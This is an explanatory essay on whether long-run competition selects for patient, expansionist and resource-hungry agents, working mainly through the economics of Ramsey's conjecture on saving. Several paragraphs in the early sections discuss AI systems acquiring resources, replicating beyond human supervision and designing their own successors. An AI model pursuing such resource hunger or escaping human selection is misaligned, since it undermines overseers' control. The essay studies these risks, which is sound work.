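# Long-run competitive selection for patient, expansionist and resource-hungry values

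## The claim and the ideas behind it

Long-run competitive selection for values is a hypothesis about who will hold the world's resources if competition goes on long enough. Agents (people, families, firms, states or artificial systems) differ in how much they care about the distant future, how readily they move into new territory and how much they want to own. Resources can also produce more resources. Capital earns a return, land feeds settlers, and a computer can run a program that earns enough to buy a second computer. If an agent reinvests more of its holdings than others do, its share of the total therefore grows each year, and if the difference lasts, its share approaches the whole. The strongest form of the claim is that unless something stops the process, patient, expansionist and resource-hungry agents will come to hold nearly everything, however few they were at the start and whether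 or not anyone wanted that result.

Economists, demographers and philosophers have proposed five processes that could select for patient, expansionist and resource-hungry values: saving, reproduction, conquest, the copying of digital minds and the settlement of space. The same arithmetic applies to all five, but the evidence for each is different, and a condition that stops one may not stop another.

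Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition has pushed in a direction almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers ate worse and fell ill more often than foragers, but they got more food from an acre, so their numbers grew, and they tended to win when the two groups fought over land. Assadi offers this as a plausible but unsettled reading of prehistory. Even if it is right, farming is a way of getting food, and it could spread without farmers wanting expansion more than foragers did. The case therefore shows competition overriding people's preferences more clearly than it shows competition changing them.

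Assadi also says any of three things could stop such a process: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong defence advantage, meaning that resources are much easier to hold than to seize. The claim's "unless" has to cover all three.

### Patience, expansion and resource hunger

Here, a *patient* agent is one with a low *discount rate*, the yearly rate at which it values a later benefit less than an equal earlier one. At 3% a year, a pleasure 23 years away counts half as much as the same pleasure today. At 0.7%, it would have to be a century away to count half as much.

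The *interest rate* is the yearly return on resources that someone lends or invests, and it is a feature of the economy rather than of anyone's values. The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey (1928) observed in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* that somebody who can borrow and lend at 5% must be equally pleased with an extra £1 now and an extra £1.05 in a year, because he can always swap one for the other. Everyone in the same loan market therefore discounts money at the same rate. They can still discount enjoyment at quite different rates, and those rates measure their patience. An agent tends to save if its discount rate for enjoyment is below the interest rate, because it gains by waiting, and tends to borrow and spend if that rate is above it.

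*Expansionist values* lead an agent or society to take new territory or unclaimed resources rather than stay within what it has. *Resource-hungry values* lead an agent to acquire and reinvest as much as it can, for whatever reason. A *final value* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental value* is something it wants only as a means to something else. A miser wants money for its own sake, while a foundation that reinvests its endowment for two centuries to build more hospitals wants money only as a means, yet their accounts may look identical. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that some instrumental values help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Resources are a standard example, along with information, self-preservation and keeping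 one's options open. Resource hunger therefore reveals little about an agent's final values.

Patience, expansionism and resource hunger do not always occur together. Ramsey's thrifty families are patient but not hungry, since they stop accumulating once they reach the highest enjoyment that income can buy. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes nearly the reverse, "locust-like" values that aim only at growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. A farmer who clears a field, exhausts it in three harvests and moves on is expansionist and impatient. A university endowment that reinvests nearly all its income and never claims land is patient and hungry but not expansionist.

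Separating these traits matters because different settings reward different ones. A loan market rewards a low discount rate, while a race for unclaimed land rewards whoever arrives first, which may take wasteful haste. So evidence that savers outgrow spenders is not evidence that conquerors outgrow those who stay home. The strongest form of the claim needs support for each trait and a reason to think the same agents end up with all of them.

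### What selection on values requires

*Selection on values* is a change in the mix of values in a population because holders of some values gain resources, copies or descendants faster than others. The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, which carry over to values with little change:

1. Agents differ in their values.
2. Those values persist in an agent's successors.
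3. How fast an agent's resources, copies or descendants grow depends on those values.

Lewontin was writing about organisms, but he pointed out that the argument doesn't depend on a particular mechanism of inheritance, so it would apply to culture as well as genes. It also doesn't depend on scarcity. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. Selection without scarcity is the relevant case for saving and for expansion into empty space, where a patient agent can end up with far more than a spendthrift without taking anything from him.

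A "successor" can be a child, an heir, a copy or the same agent at a later date. A foundation with a fixed charter meets the second condition without having offspring, but ordinary people may not meet it. Ramsey considered a society in which people don't care about their heirs, start work with no capital, and spend their savings on an annuity before they die. The more patient people build up more capital in mid-life, but they pass none of it on, so savers don't become a permanently richer class.

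The third condition also has to hold for long enough. Assadi observes that when technology changes quickly, a practice that is advantageous at one level of technology may lose its advantage before it has spread through the population. He thinks this is one reason competition looks weak in the modern world and might look stronger again if technology levels off.

Nothing in the list requires an agent to want to win. Lo and Zhao (2026) argue in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that in AI lineages, meaning families of systems that share a design, behaviour that leads to more copying becomes more common even if no system intends to reproduce.

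### The arithmetic of unequal growth

Suppose the resources of group A grow at a rate g₁ and those of group B at a rate g₂. After t years the ratio of their holdings is

A(t) / B(t) = (A(0) / B(0)) × exp((g₁ − g₂)t)

where exp is the exponential function. The ratio depends on the gap between the two rates multiplied by time, so a small gap over a long period does the same work as a large gap over a short one.

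Suppose a group starts with 1% of all resources in a world where everyone earns 5% a year. If the group reinvests 90% of its return and everyone else reinvests half, the group's holdings grow at 4.5% a year and everyone else's at 2.5%. For the group to hold 99% of all resources, the ratio of its holdings to everyone else's must rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.19, and dividing that by the 0.02 gap in growth rates gives about 460 years. The group's share rises slowly at first, reaching only 7% after a century, and passes half at about 230 years.

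The time a group needs to pass 99% of the total depends much less on its starting share than on the gap in growth rates. Starting with a ten-thousandth of the total instead of a hundredth increases the time from 460 years to 690, while halving the gap doubles it.

However, the formula assumes a steady 5% return while total resources grow roughly ten million-fold over those 460 years, which is a very strong assumption. Even the losing group grows almost 100,000-fold, so it ends up enormously rich but with a tiny share of the total. The gap between the groups' growth rates is a fixed 40% of the return, so if returns fall to zero, the gap closes and the shares stop changing.

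The formula also assumes that successors save exactly as their predecessors did. The Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary theory, drops that assumption. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in a few lines. In words:

change in the average trait = covariance of the trait with relative growth + average change in the trait between parent and successor

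The covariance is the part due to selection. In the example, the trait is the fraction of the return that agents reinvest. Its average over all resources starts at 50.4%. Selection raises this average by less than a hundredth of a percentage point in the first year, because nearly all agents reinvest the same fraction, which leaves little variation for selection to act on. When the two groups are equal in size, selection raises the average by about 0.2 percentage points a year.

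The other term, the change in transmission, can cancel the whole effect. Suppose 1% of the thrifty group's wealth passes each year to heirs who save like everyone else, or about a quarter over a 30-year generation, and none passes back. The group's share of wealth then levels off at one half instead of approaching the whole. If 2% passes each year, or about 45% per generation, the group's share never grows. The ceiling on its share is 1 − m/(g₁ − g₂), where m is the fraction that passes each year and g₁ − g₂ is the gap between the two groups' growth rates. The claim thus depends on children keeping their parents' habits about as much as it depends on those habits making wealth grow faster.

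Harris describes a related effect in biology, "survival of the flattest". A population on a low, broad fitness peak can beat one on a tall, narrow peak, because offspring that differ from their parents lose more fitness on the narrow peak. By the same reasoning, a moderately thrifty way of life that children reliably keep up might outlast an extremely thrifty one that half of them abandon. The problem is especially acute for AI systems that design their own successors, since a successor may have little in common with its parent. Harris shows that in this case average fitness need not rise without further assumptions. It converges on the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper bound and every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself.

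### From Ramsey to the AI debate

Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation ought to save, and he thought it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments. The claim appears only on his last page, where families that live forever and differ in their discount rates divide into a thrifty class with all it could want and an improvident class at bare subsistence. The modern form of this result, the *Ramsey conjecture*, is that the most patient households own all the capital in the long run.

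Explicit models of selection on preferences appeared around 1990, with Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart's "Malthusian Selection of Preferences" (1990) and Lawrence Blume and David Easley's "Evolution and Market Behavior" (1992). Robin Hanson compared the two in *Evolved Preferences* (1997), a short online message. By his summary, Blume and Easley found that asexual reproduction selects for investors with minimal discounting, moderate risk aversion and beliefs as close as possible to the truth. Hansson and Stuart found that sexual reproduction in a stable population selects for less patience, with a discount of a factor of two per generation. The amount of patience that selection produces therefore differs between the two results, depending on how inheritance works. Hanson expected the longer horizon to win as people found ways other than sex to pass on information.

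Hanson applied the argument to a race to colonize space in 1998. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom extended it beyond patience, arguing that freewheeling evolution could gradually eliminate everything people care about, and that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this.

Similar worries about artificial systems are just as old. Lo and Zhao cite a 1991 essay in which Farmer and Belin argued that self-reproducing artificial life could evolve beyond human control. They also cite Omohundro's 2008 argument that capable goal-directed systems may develop incentives to acquire resources and preserve themselves, and Hendrycks's 2023 argument that competition between AI developers can favour such tendencies.

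Much of the debate in 2025 and 2026 has been about who controls the copying of AIs. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and decide what reproduces, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, are sceptical of Hendrycks's argument but agree with him that AIs could gravely endanger human societies if they competed and reproduced without human supervision. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded to Boudry's criticism of *Evolvable AI* in *Reply to Boudry*, noting that he shared their view of the danger and disputed only how near it was.

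*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) is more dismissive. It argues that natural selection produces a drive for dominance, whereas AI is selected for usefulness to its users, which makes it sycophantic instead of ambitious. This seems right, up to a point, about breeder scenarios, in which users select the AIs. The argument is weaker where users stop selecting them. Even where users continue, one who wants to get rich may find a resource-hungry assistant very useful.

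The answer is more conditional in Lo and Zhao's purely theoretical model. Each AI system either spends some of its resources on helping humans or spends everything on replicating itself, which is about as resource-hungry as possible. Selection can still favour lineages that give some help, provided that systems in the same lineage sometimes fail together and humans take care to restore the helpful ones. This advantage can disappear once AI systems become good enough at restoring themselves, or once humans no longer have a reason to make the effort to tell the helpful ones from the rest.

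## Why the most patient saver ends up owning the capital

Saving has the most developed theory of the five processes. The earlier example of a thrifty group assumed a fixed return and fixed saving rates. In models of the Ramsey conjecture, households choose how much to save, and their total savings determine the return. The return falls as capital builds up, which makes the outcome more lopsided because a low return discourages impatient households before patient ones.

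### The model

The modern version of the model comes from Becker's *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980). In *On Ramsey's conjecture*, Mitra and Sorger (2013) analysed the same economy in continuous time, as Ramsey had.

The economy has a fixed number of households that live forever, which can be thought of as families whose members care about their heirs as much as themselves. Every household supplies the same amount of labour. Households can consume the economy's single good or turn it into capital, as a farmer can eat grain or sow it. Firms hire labour and rent capital, paying for each unit what one more would add to output. Because labour is fixed, each further unit of capital adds less to output than the one before, so the interest rate falls and wages rise as capital accumulates.

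Households always want to consume more, though an extra unit matters less to them the more they already have. They foresee all future wages and interest rates correctly and treat them as beyond their influence. They may start with different amounts of capital, and they have different discount rates. Nobody can borrow: a household can spend its capital down to zero, but it can't go below zero by promising to repay out of future wages. Each household's capital changes according to

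change in capital = r × capital + wage − consumption

where r is the interest rate after subtracting the wear and tear on capital.

### The rule for consumption

A household that owns some capital can move consumption between this year and next. If the interest rate is 5% and the household's discount rate is 3%, it gains by saving. The more consumption it moves into the future, the less it values an extra unit then. It stops moving consumption when this value, called marginal utility, is falling by about 2% a year, which is the interest rate minus the discount rate.

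How much consumption growth this takes depends on the *curvature* of utility, the percentage by which marginal utility falls when consumption rises by 1%. Writing ρ for the discount rate and σ for the curvature,

growth rate of consumption = (r − ρ) / σ

If utility is the logarithm of consumption, σ is 1 and the household's consumption grows at 2% a year. A household with a σ of 2 is just as patient but dislikes uneven consumption across years more, so its consumption grows at only 1% a year.

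If a household's discount rate is above the interest rate, it wants its consumption to fall over time. With log utility, a household that discounts at 5% and earns 3% wants its consumption to fall by 2% a year, so it starts by consuming more than its income and drawing on its capital. The rule stops applying once the capital is gone. The household would still like to spend future wages early, but it is not allowed to borrow, so it consumes exactly what it earns.

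### Why only one discount rate survives

In a steady state, nothing changes from year to year. If a household owns capital and its consumption is constant, its discount rate must equal the interest rate. As Hayashi (2020) points out in *Investment in time preference and long-run distribution*, the single interest rate can't equal several different discount rates. So all the owners of capital must have the same discount rate.

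In the long run, the interest rate must equal the lowest discount rate of any household. Suppose households discount at 3%, 4% and 5%, and the interest rate is 4%. The household that discounts at 3% still gains by saving, so capital keeps growing and the interest rate keeps falling until it reaches 3%. By then the other two households have spent their capital, because it earns less than they need to make waiting worthwhile. The patient household ends up owning the capital without taking anything from the others, because its saving lowers the return until they no longer want to save.

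Who owns the capital in the steady state depends only on the ranking of discount rates. If the most patient household discounts at 3%, a household that discounts at 3.01% ends up with as little capital as one that discounts at 10%. If two households tied for the lowest rate, both could keep capital, but Mitra and Sorger assume no tie. The curvature of the utility function doesn't affect who owns the capital either, because consumption isn't growing.

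This argument depends heavily on diminishing returns. Hayashi also describes the case of a constant interest rate, in which households with discount rates below it grow rich without limit and the others dwindle. Several fortunes can then grow at once, and the most patient household need not have the fastest-growing one. Each household's consumption grows at a rate of (r − ρ)/σ, where r is the interest rate, ρ is the household's discount rate and σ is the curvature of its utility function. At an interest rate of 5%, a household with a discount rate of 1% and a curvature of 4 has consumption growth of 1% a year, while one with a discount rate of 2% and a curvature of 1 has growth of 3%. The second household ends up with nearly all the wealth, even though it is less patient.

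The size of the gap in discount rates also affects how long a less patient household takes to run out of capital. Suppose a household has log utility and capital worth ten years' wages, in an economy with steady wages and an interest rate that has already settled at 3%. If its discount rate is 5%, it starts by consuming about 1.9 times its wage and runs out of capital in roughly 33 years. At 3.1%, this takes about 295 years, and at 3.01%, about 2,700. In theory, the final distribution is the same in all three cases, but the prediction is much weaker if preferences must stay unchanged for 2,700 years rather than 33.

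### Two households

Suppose owners of capital receive 30% of output and workers receive 70%. Two households do equal amounts of work, but one is more patient than the other. In the steady state, the patient household gets all of the capital income and half of the wages, or 65% of output. The impatient household gets the other 35%, all of it from wages.

The gap in consumption is smaller, because the owner has to replace capital as it wears out. If the patient household discounts the future at 3% a year and 5% of the capital wears out each year, capital must earn 8% before wear and tear. The capital stock is then worth 3.75 years of output, and replacing what wears out takes 18.75% of output each year. The patient household ends up with about 57% of all consumption and the impatient one with 43%.

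So the most patient household can own all the capital without receiving nearly all the income. With a hundred households, it would receive 30.7% of income and each of the others 0.7%, about a 44-fold difference, but the others together would still receive over two-thirds of the total. Their wages protect them only as long as labour is worth paying for.

The patient household in this example is also less acquisitive than the strongest form of the claim requires. Once the interest rate equals its discount rate, the household replaces worn-out capital and consumes the rest of its income, so its wealth stays constant.

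The model assumes that every household treats the interest rate as beyond its influence. This looks awkward once a single household owns all the capital, because its saving then determines the interest rate, and a real owner would probably notice. The assumption is easier to accept if "the most patient household" stands for a large class of equally patient families, none of which owns much of the capital.

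### When the impatient can borrow

In this model, impatient households keep their wages only because nobody can lend against them. With full credit, a household can sell its entire future income and spend the proceeds whenever it likes, so the consumption rule applies to every household at all times. With log utility, the patient household's consumption grows at r − ρ₁ and the impatient one's at r − ρ₂, so the ratio of patient to impatient consumption grows at ρ₂ − ρ₁ regardless of the interest rate. If the two discount rates differ by two percentage points, the ratio doubles about every 35 years. Over 500 years it rises by a factor of exp(0.02 × 500) = exp(10), or about 22,000.

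The impatient household does consume more at first. Suppose the two households discount at 3% and 5% and start with equal wealth, counting the value of their future wages. With log utility, a household always consumes a fraction of its wealth equal to its discount rate, so the impatient one starts by consuming two-thirds more than the patient one. Its consumption stays higher for about 25 years, but eventually nearly all its wages go to its creditor. In the two-household example, the patient household's share of income would rise from 65% towards 100%. Of that 100%, 30 points would come from capital, 35 from its own work and 35 from interest on its loans.

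High curvature slows this down considerably. If both households have a curvature of 2, the consumption ratio grows at 1% a year and rises only about 148-fold in 500 years.

Full credit also changes how patient the economy is as a whole. In *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005) studied groups that share resources efficiently, so that no member could do better without another doing worse. They showed that such a group behaves like a single agent whose discount rate falls over time, even if every member's rate is constant, provided that each member minds a gamble of a given size less as he gets richer. Under log utility, which meets this condition, the group's rate is the average of its members' rates, weighted by their consumption. If the two households begin with equal consumption, the average is 4%. It falls to 3.24% after a century and about 3.04%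 after two, because the patient household accounts for a growing share of consumption. This is selection on values in the sense that matters here, since neither household has become more patient.

This outcome is not obviously bad. Hayashi notes that it is efficient and, if households have equal earnings and starting capital, also fair in the technical sense that no household, comparing whole plans at the outset, would swap its own for another's. The impatient households simply consume earlier. A ban on borrowing leaves them better off in the distant future, but it also blocks loans that both sides want, since someone who discounts at 5% would gladly borrow at 4% from someone who discounts at 3%.

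Hayashi has two replies to the defence of full credit. First, a plan that looked acceptable at the start may still produce inequality that people needn't accept when it arrives. Second, if a household is really a family, nobody chose which family or generation to be born into, or how patient to be. The second reply seems decisive over 500 years, because the defence treats the person who enjoyed the early consumption and the person who works to repay it as one consumer, though many generations separate them.

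### From Ramsey's conjecture to a proof

Ramsey allowed borrowing, but his conjecture still differs from the modern version, because his thrifty families can have enough. Call the income that gives a family the greatest possible enjoyment x₁, and bare subsistence x₂. If m of the n families are thrifty, meaning that their discount rates are below the interest rate, total income in equilibrium must be

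m × x₁ + (n − m) × x₂

A higher interest rate puts more families in the thrifty class, which raises the total they need. It also comes with less capital, and so less output. In general, only one interest rate makes the total they need match output.

Ramsey's rich, thrifty class can therefore contain families with many different discount rates, because they stop saving when they have enough, before the most patient family has driven the return on capital down to its own discount rate. The modern result, in which a single household ends up owning the capital, requires people who differ in patience and also never have enough.

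Ramsey's argument also applied only to an economy already in equilibrium. He warned that getting there might take centuries, or that the economy might only approach equilibrium without ever reaching it. In 1980, Becker assumed that households can't borrow, dropped Ramsey's assumption that enjoyment has a maximum, and proved that there is exactly one steady state, in which the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages. His proof also leaves open whether an economy that starts elsewhere will ever reach that state.

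Truman Bewley's *An integration of equilibrium theory and turnpike theory* (1982) settles the case of full credit, in which a finite number of immortal consumers can trade goods across all future dates. As Mitra and Sorger summarize his result, everyone except the most patient household consumes nothing after some finite time. In the log-utility example, consumption never reaches exactly zero, because the value of an extra unit rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. But it keeps shrinking, and once it has fallen by a factor of 22,000, the difference from zero has little practical importance.

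Mitra and Sorger proved that in a continuous-time economy without borrowing, every path leads to the steady state, and after some finite date the most patient household owns all the capital for good. They give no general figure for how long this takes.

Part of their proof shows why an impatient household can't hold capital forever. Suppose it did. The consumption rule would then apply to it at every date, and its marginal utility would keep rising relative to the patient household's, at a rate equal to the gap in their discount rates. The patient household's marginal utility can't fall to zero, because the economy can't produce unlimited consumption. So the impatient household's marginal utility would have to rise without limit, and its consumption would have to fall towards zero. But wages eventually stay above some positive level, so the household would be better off consuming its whole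 wage and letting its capital wear out. It must therefore run out of capital at some point, and must do so again if it ever rebuilds its savings.

This argument alone doesn't rule out an impatient household repeatedly running out of capital and starting to save again. Mitra and Sorger show that this can't happen in continuous time. They also show that no other pattern of saving could raise the economy's total consumption at some dates without lowering it at others.

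### Where the result fails

Whether the theorem holds depends on whether time is continuous or divided into separate periods. According to Mitra and Sorger, if households make decisions once per period, the only major result that economists can prove under standard assumptions is the weaker one that every household except the most patient runs out of capital again and again. These households need not stay without capital. In an example that Michael Stern constructed and Becker reported in his survey *Equilibrium Dynamics with Many Agents* (2006), the capital of the impatient doesn't even approach zero over time. They keep running out and saving up again, and the swings never die away.

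An impatient household may save in such an economy because wages and interest rates fluctuate. If it earns a good wage this period and expects a poor one next period, it has a reason to save even at an interest rate below its discount rate. The patient household may likewise have a reason to spend everything in some periods. In *On Ramsey equilibrium*, Becker, Dubey and Mitra (2014) constructed an example that sharply contradicts the conjecture, because the most patient household itself runs out of capital infinitely often.

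The same paper gives a condition under which the conjecture does hold. Economists already knew that the most patient household ends up with all the capital if an increase in the capital stock always raises its owners' total income. But an increase can also lower that income. If the capital stock rises from 100 to 110 and the return before wear and tear falls from 8% to 7%, the owners' income falls from 8 to 7.7. According to *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing*, Becker and colleagues weakened the condition to require only that more capital raises the highest income any one household could have, which is the income from all the capital plus that household's own wage.

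The weaker condition helps most when there are few households. In the numerical example, the ten extra units of capital add about 0.75 to output, so total wages rise by about 1.05. With two households, each gets half of that, which is more than the 0.3 lost on capital. With a hundred households, each gets only about 0.01, so the highest possible income falls. But if capital always receives 30% of output, its owners' income rises whenever output does, and even the stricter condition holds.

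Other changes restore the result too. *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* cites an unpublished proof by Borissov that the economy settles down if firms pay wages before production instead of after it. Because the result can depend on when wages are paid, it is more delicate than the simple steady-state argument suggests. Still, the exceptions seem to need capital to change a lot within a single period, and Ramsey observed that "a great deal cannot be saved in a short time". The exceptions are therefore more plausible if a period is a generation than if it is a month.

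### If patience can change

All of these results assume that a household's discount rate never changes. If it can change, households with different discount rates may all come to match the one interest rate. In one group of models that Hayashi reviews, people become less patient as they consume more. A rich household's discount rate then rises and a poor household's falls until both equal the interest rate, and both households can keep their capital.

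This depends on the doubtful assumption that the rich are less patient. Hayashi regards the opposite pattern as the natural one empirically, though he accepts that the direction of cause and effect is still unclear. In his own model, families build up patience by investing in it, mainly through education, and it fades if they stop. At a constant interest rate, households are divided by a threshold that depends on both their wealth and their patience. Those above it invest in patience, save more and grow steadily richer, while those below it stop investing, become less patient and lose their wealth. The same thing happens if returns to capital diminish only slightly.

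Society therefore still splits into two classes, but for a different reason. In Mitra and Sorger's continuous-time model, the household with the lowest discount rate eventually owns all the capital, even if it starts with almost none. In Hayashi's, poverty may make a household impatient, and wealth may keep a rich one patient. An observer would see patient households holding the wealth in either model, but their initial patience determines which households those are only in Mitra and Sorger's.

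These models simplify by assuming that households have fixed patience, never die, face no risk, pay no taxes and make no mistakes about the future.

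## What keeps patient savers from owning everything

In Becker's model, every household except the most patient ends up with no capital, which doesn't happen in any real economy. Andolfatto and Redekop (1998) point out in *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth* that a significant part of the population owns some wealth, and that not all of these people are especially patient.

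### How closely wealth follows patience

In *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality* (2020), Epper, Fehr and colleagues had about 3,600 middle-aged Danes choose between sums of real money paid sooner or later, and matched the choices to administrative records of each person's wealth. From 2001 to 2015, the most patient third ranked on average 6 to 7 percentiles higher in wealth than the least patient third, among people of the same age. If patience alone determined wealth rank, the gap would be about 67 percentiles.

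The link between patience and wealth is still substantial. The most patient third had 215,000 kroner more than the least patient third, about half of median wealth. Patience predicted a person's wealth rank as well as education did, and half as well as parental wealth did. It made almost no difference among the poorest, probably because people who have no savings and can't borrow can't reduce their wealth further, however impatient they are.

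Wealth might also make people patient, as Hayashi suggests. But Epper and colleagues found a similar link between patience and wealth among 2,548 people who had answered a cruder survey question about patience at age 18 to 21, about 30 years before the wealth records begin. In the main sample, about three-quarters of the link remained after they controlled for 70 other factors, including income, education and parental wealth. Saving is therefore probably part of the explanation, though nobody can randomly assign patience to test this.

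The same pattern appears between countries. *Cross-country variation in patience, persistent current account imbalances* finds that countries with more patient people tend to run lasting current account surpluses, which means they lend abroad and build up foreign assets.

*How Important is Discount Rate Heterogeneity for Wealth Inequality?* (2005) estimates that differences in patience, measured by discount rates, add 0.06 to 0.11 to the Gini coefficient of wealth and 3 to 13 percentage points to the richest 1%'s share. The Gini coefficient runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one household owns everything. The larger effects occur when parents leave large bequests and patience is strongly persistent.

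### Heirs who are less patient

In Andolfatto and Redekop's model, patience does not persist from one generation to the next. Everyone faces the same chance of dying each year. An heir inherits the family fortune but draws a new level of patience at random from a fixed distribution. People leave wealth behind because they die before spending it all, not because they save for their heirs.

A person's *discount factor* is the weight she gives to enjoyment a year from now relative to enjoyment today, or 1 / (1 + discount rate). At constant wages and interest rates, she builds up wealth if

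discount factor ≥ 1 / [(1 + r)(1 − d)]

where r is the interest rate after wear and tear and d is the yearly chance of death. If r is 5% and d is 2%, the threshold is 0.972, which corresponds to a discount rate of 2.9%. Someone who discounts at 4% would save if she expected to live forever, but here she runs her wealth down, because she may not live to enjoy it.

Andolfatto and Redekop prove that the distribution of wealth settles into the same pattern wherever it starts, as long as some people fall on each side of the threshold. Patient people are richer on average, but some spendthrifts who have just inherited a fortune are richer than patient people who have just inherited nothing from a spendthrift.

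Selection for patience continues in this economy, but deaths partly undo it because patient people can have impatient heirs. Suppose half of all people are patient, and their wealth grows two percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. If 2% of people die each year and each heir is equally likely to be patient or impatient, the patient half's share of wealth levels off at about 71%. If half of the heirs take after their parents and the rest have even odds, the share levels off at 81%, and if nine in ten take after their parents, at 95%. Stefanski and Trew (2019) cite evidence that preferences are highly persistent between generations, so assuming even odds for every heir probably exaggerates how much inheritance limits the patient half's share.

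Patience might also change at random during a household's life. Suen (2012), in *Time Preference and the Distributions of Wealth and Income*, describes how Krusell and Smith added random discount rates to a standard model of inequality in 1998. With income risk alone, the model had produced too little wealth at the top, and the change improved the fit. Random changes in patience affect selection much as heirs who differ from their parents do, except that the change happens within a lifetime. A saver's fortune has little time to grow if her patience lasts only a few years, but if patience lasts for centuries, the result comes close to Becker's.

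### Newcomers, taxes and a taste for wealth

Population growth can weaken concentration even if patience never changes. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin (2025) add a steady flow of new households that live forever but arrive with no capital. Existing households don't take these newcomers into account when they save. Under standard assumptions about production and utility, Bouché and Pakhnin prove that the economy has exactly one stationary equilibrium in per-capita terms. In that equilibrium, either the most patient households own all the capital or less patient ones own some too.

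The consumption rule from the last section suggests why both forms are possible. Newcomers start with no wealth, so capital per head can hold steady only if the interest rate stays above the lowest discount rate. Suppose the most patient households discount at 3% and the next most patient at 4%. Only the most patient save if the interest rate settles at 3.5%, but both groups save if it settles at 4.5%. Bouché and Pakhnin show that public debt, a tax on labour income or a subsidy to capital can move an economy from total concentration to shared ownership. Public debt, for instance, gives people something other than capital to put their savings in, which tends to push the interest rate up.

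A progressive tax can stop concentration more directly. Suen cites a 1997 paper in which Sarte added such a tax to Becker's model and found that several groups kept their wealth. Suppose capital earns 6% and the tax rate on this return rises with wealth. A household that discounts at 5% stops saving once the tax takes about 17% of its return, and one that discounts at 3% stops at 50%, because each then earns its discount rate after tax. The patient household is richer, but its share no longer grows. The tax limits concentration only while it remains in place, and the richest households have the most to gain from repealing it.

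Suen's own model relies on a taste for wealth itself, whether for status or because people treat getting rich as an end. Such a household gets something from its capital besides interest, so it will hold capital even when the interest rate is below its discount rate. In the simplest version, with log utility and no growth, his condition for saving becomes

wealth / consumption = θ / (ρ − r)

where θ is the strength of the taste for wealth, ρ is the discount rate and r is the interest rate. With a θ of 0.05 and an interest rate of 3%, a household that discounts at 5% holds wealth worth two and a half years of its consumption. One that discounts at 4% holds five years' worth, and one that discounts at 3.1% holds 50.

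Everyone therefore keeps some capital, and Suen finds that a stronger taste for wealth makes the distribution more equal. When he fits the model to American data, it still produces a large group with little wealth and a tiny group with a great deal. The model poses a problem for the claim that patient and resource-hungry agents will own nearly everything, because in it a shared desire for wealth stops the most patient from owning it all.

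However, Suen assumes that everyone has the same taste for wealth. In the formula, doubling θ raises a household's wealth relative to its consumption as much as halving the gap between its discount rate and the interest rate. If tastes differed, an impatient person with a strong taste for wealth could end up richer than a patient person who cared only about consumption. Selection would then favour a combination of patience and taste for wealth, and other households would still keep some wealth.

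### Betting on an uncertain future

When households can't foresee the future, their wealth also depends on how well they bet on it. Blume and Easley summarize their 1992 result on this in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007). Each trader has one rule for how much wealth to save and another for how to divide the savings among assets that pay off in different events. A trader whose rules give the highest expected growth in wealth share eventually owns everything.

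A trader achieves this by saving at least as large a fraction of wealth as anyone else and dividing the savings in proportion to the true probabilities. If the chance of rain is 70%, the trader puts 70% of the savings into the asset that pays when it rains. A very patient trader with correct beliefs and log utility would behave like this. In the 1992 model, selection favours a particular attitude to risk as well as patience, and a rational trader with a different attitude can lose everything to an irrational one.

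That changes if traders also choose how much to save and markets are *complete*, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible event at every date. For this case, Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, combine the two into a *survival index*:

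survival index = log(discount factor) − relative entropy of beliefs

The relative entropy measures how far a trader's beliefs are from the truth. If event s has true probability p(s) and the trader believes it is q(s), the relative entropy is the sum over all events of

p(s) × log[p(s) / q(s)]

It is zero if the trader is exactly right. For someone who thinks a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time, it is about 0.02.

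Suppose Ann has a discount factor of 0.96 and correct beliefs, while Ben has a discount factor of 0.97 and an error of 0.02. Ann's index is log 0.96, or −0.0408, and Ben's is log 0.97 − 0.02, or −0.0505. Ben is more patient, but Ann's index is higher, so his consumption eventually shrinks towards zero. With log utility, the ratio of her consumption to his doubles about every 72 years on average. Ben would win if his error were small enough, and the two would tie if he thought the coin landed heads about 57% of the time.

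The proof resembles the one for Ramsey's conjecture. In a complete market, the ratio of two traders' marginal utilities changes each year because they discount the future at different rates and gave different probabilities to what actually happened. Over many years, luck averages out, and the logarithm of the ratio drifts at a rate equal to the gap between the two indices. Ben's marginal utility therefore rises without limit relative to Ann's, and because total output is bounded, his consumption must shrink towards zero. Blume and Easley warn that the result may fail if output grows too quickly.

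Errors in belief can override patience for as long as they last. Blume and Easley note that, under suitable conditions, traders who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule will all eventually learn the truth if it is among the possibilities they consider at the start. Their average error then falls towards zero, and any lasting difference in discount factors decides the outcome. So in a complete market, uncertainty slows selection for patience, and stops it only if patient people keep making mistakes that others avoid.

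Real markets are far from complete, since hardly anyone can sell all their future wages or insure against every misfortune. In Blume and Easley's examples with incomplete markets, traders who are too optimistic about an asset bid up its price. Accurate traders see that it now offers a poor return, so they consume more and save less. This is the right choice given their preferences, but the optimists save more and eventually own everything. Selection in such a market favors any trait that makes people save, including excessive optimism as well as patience.

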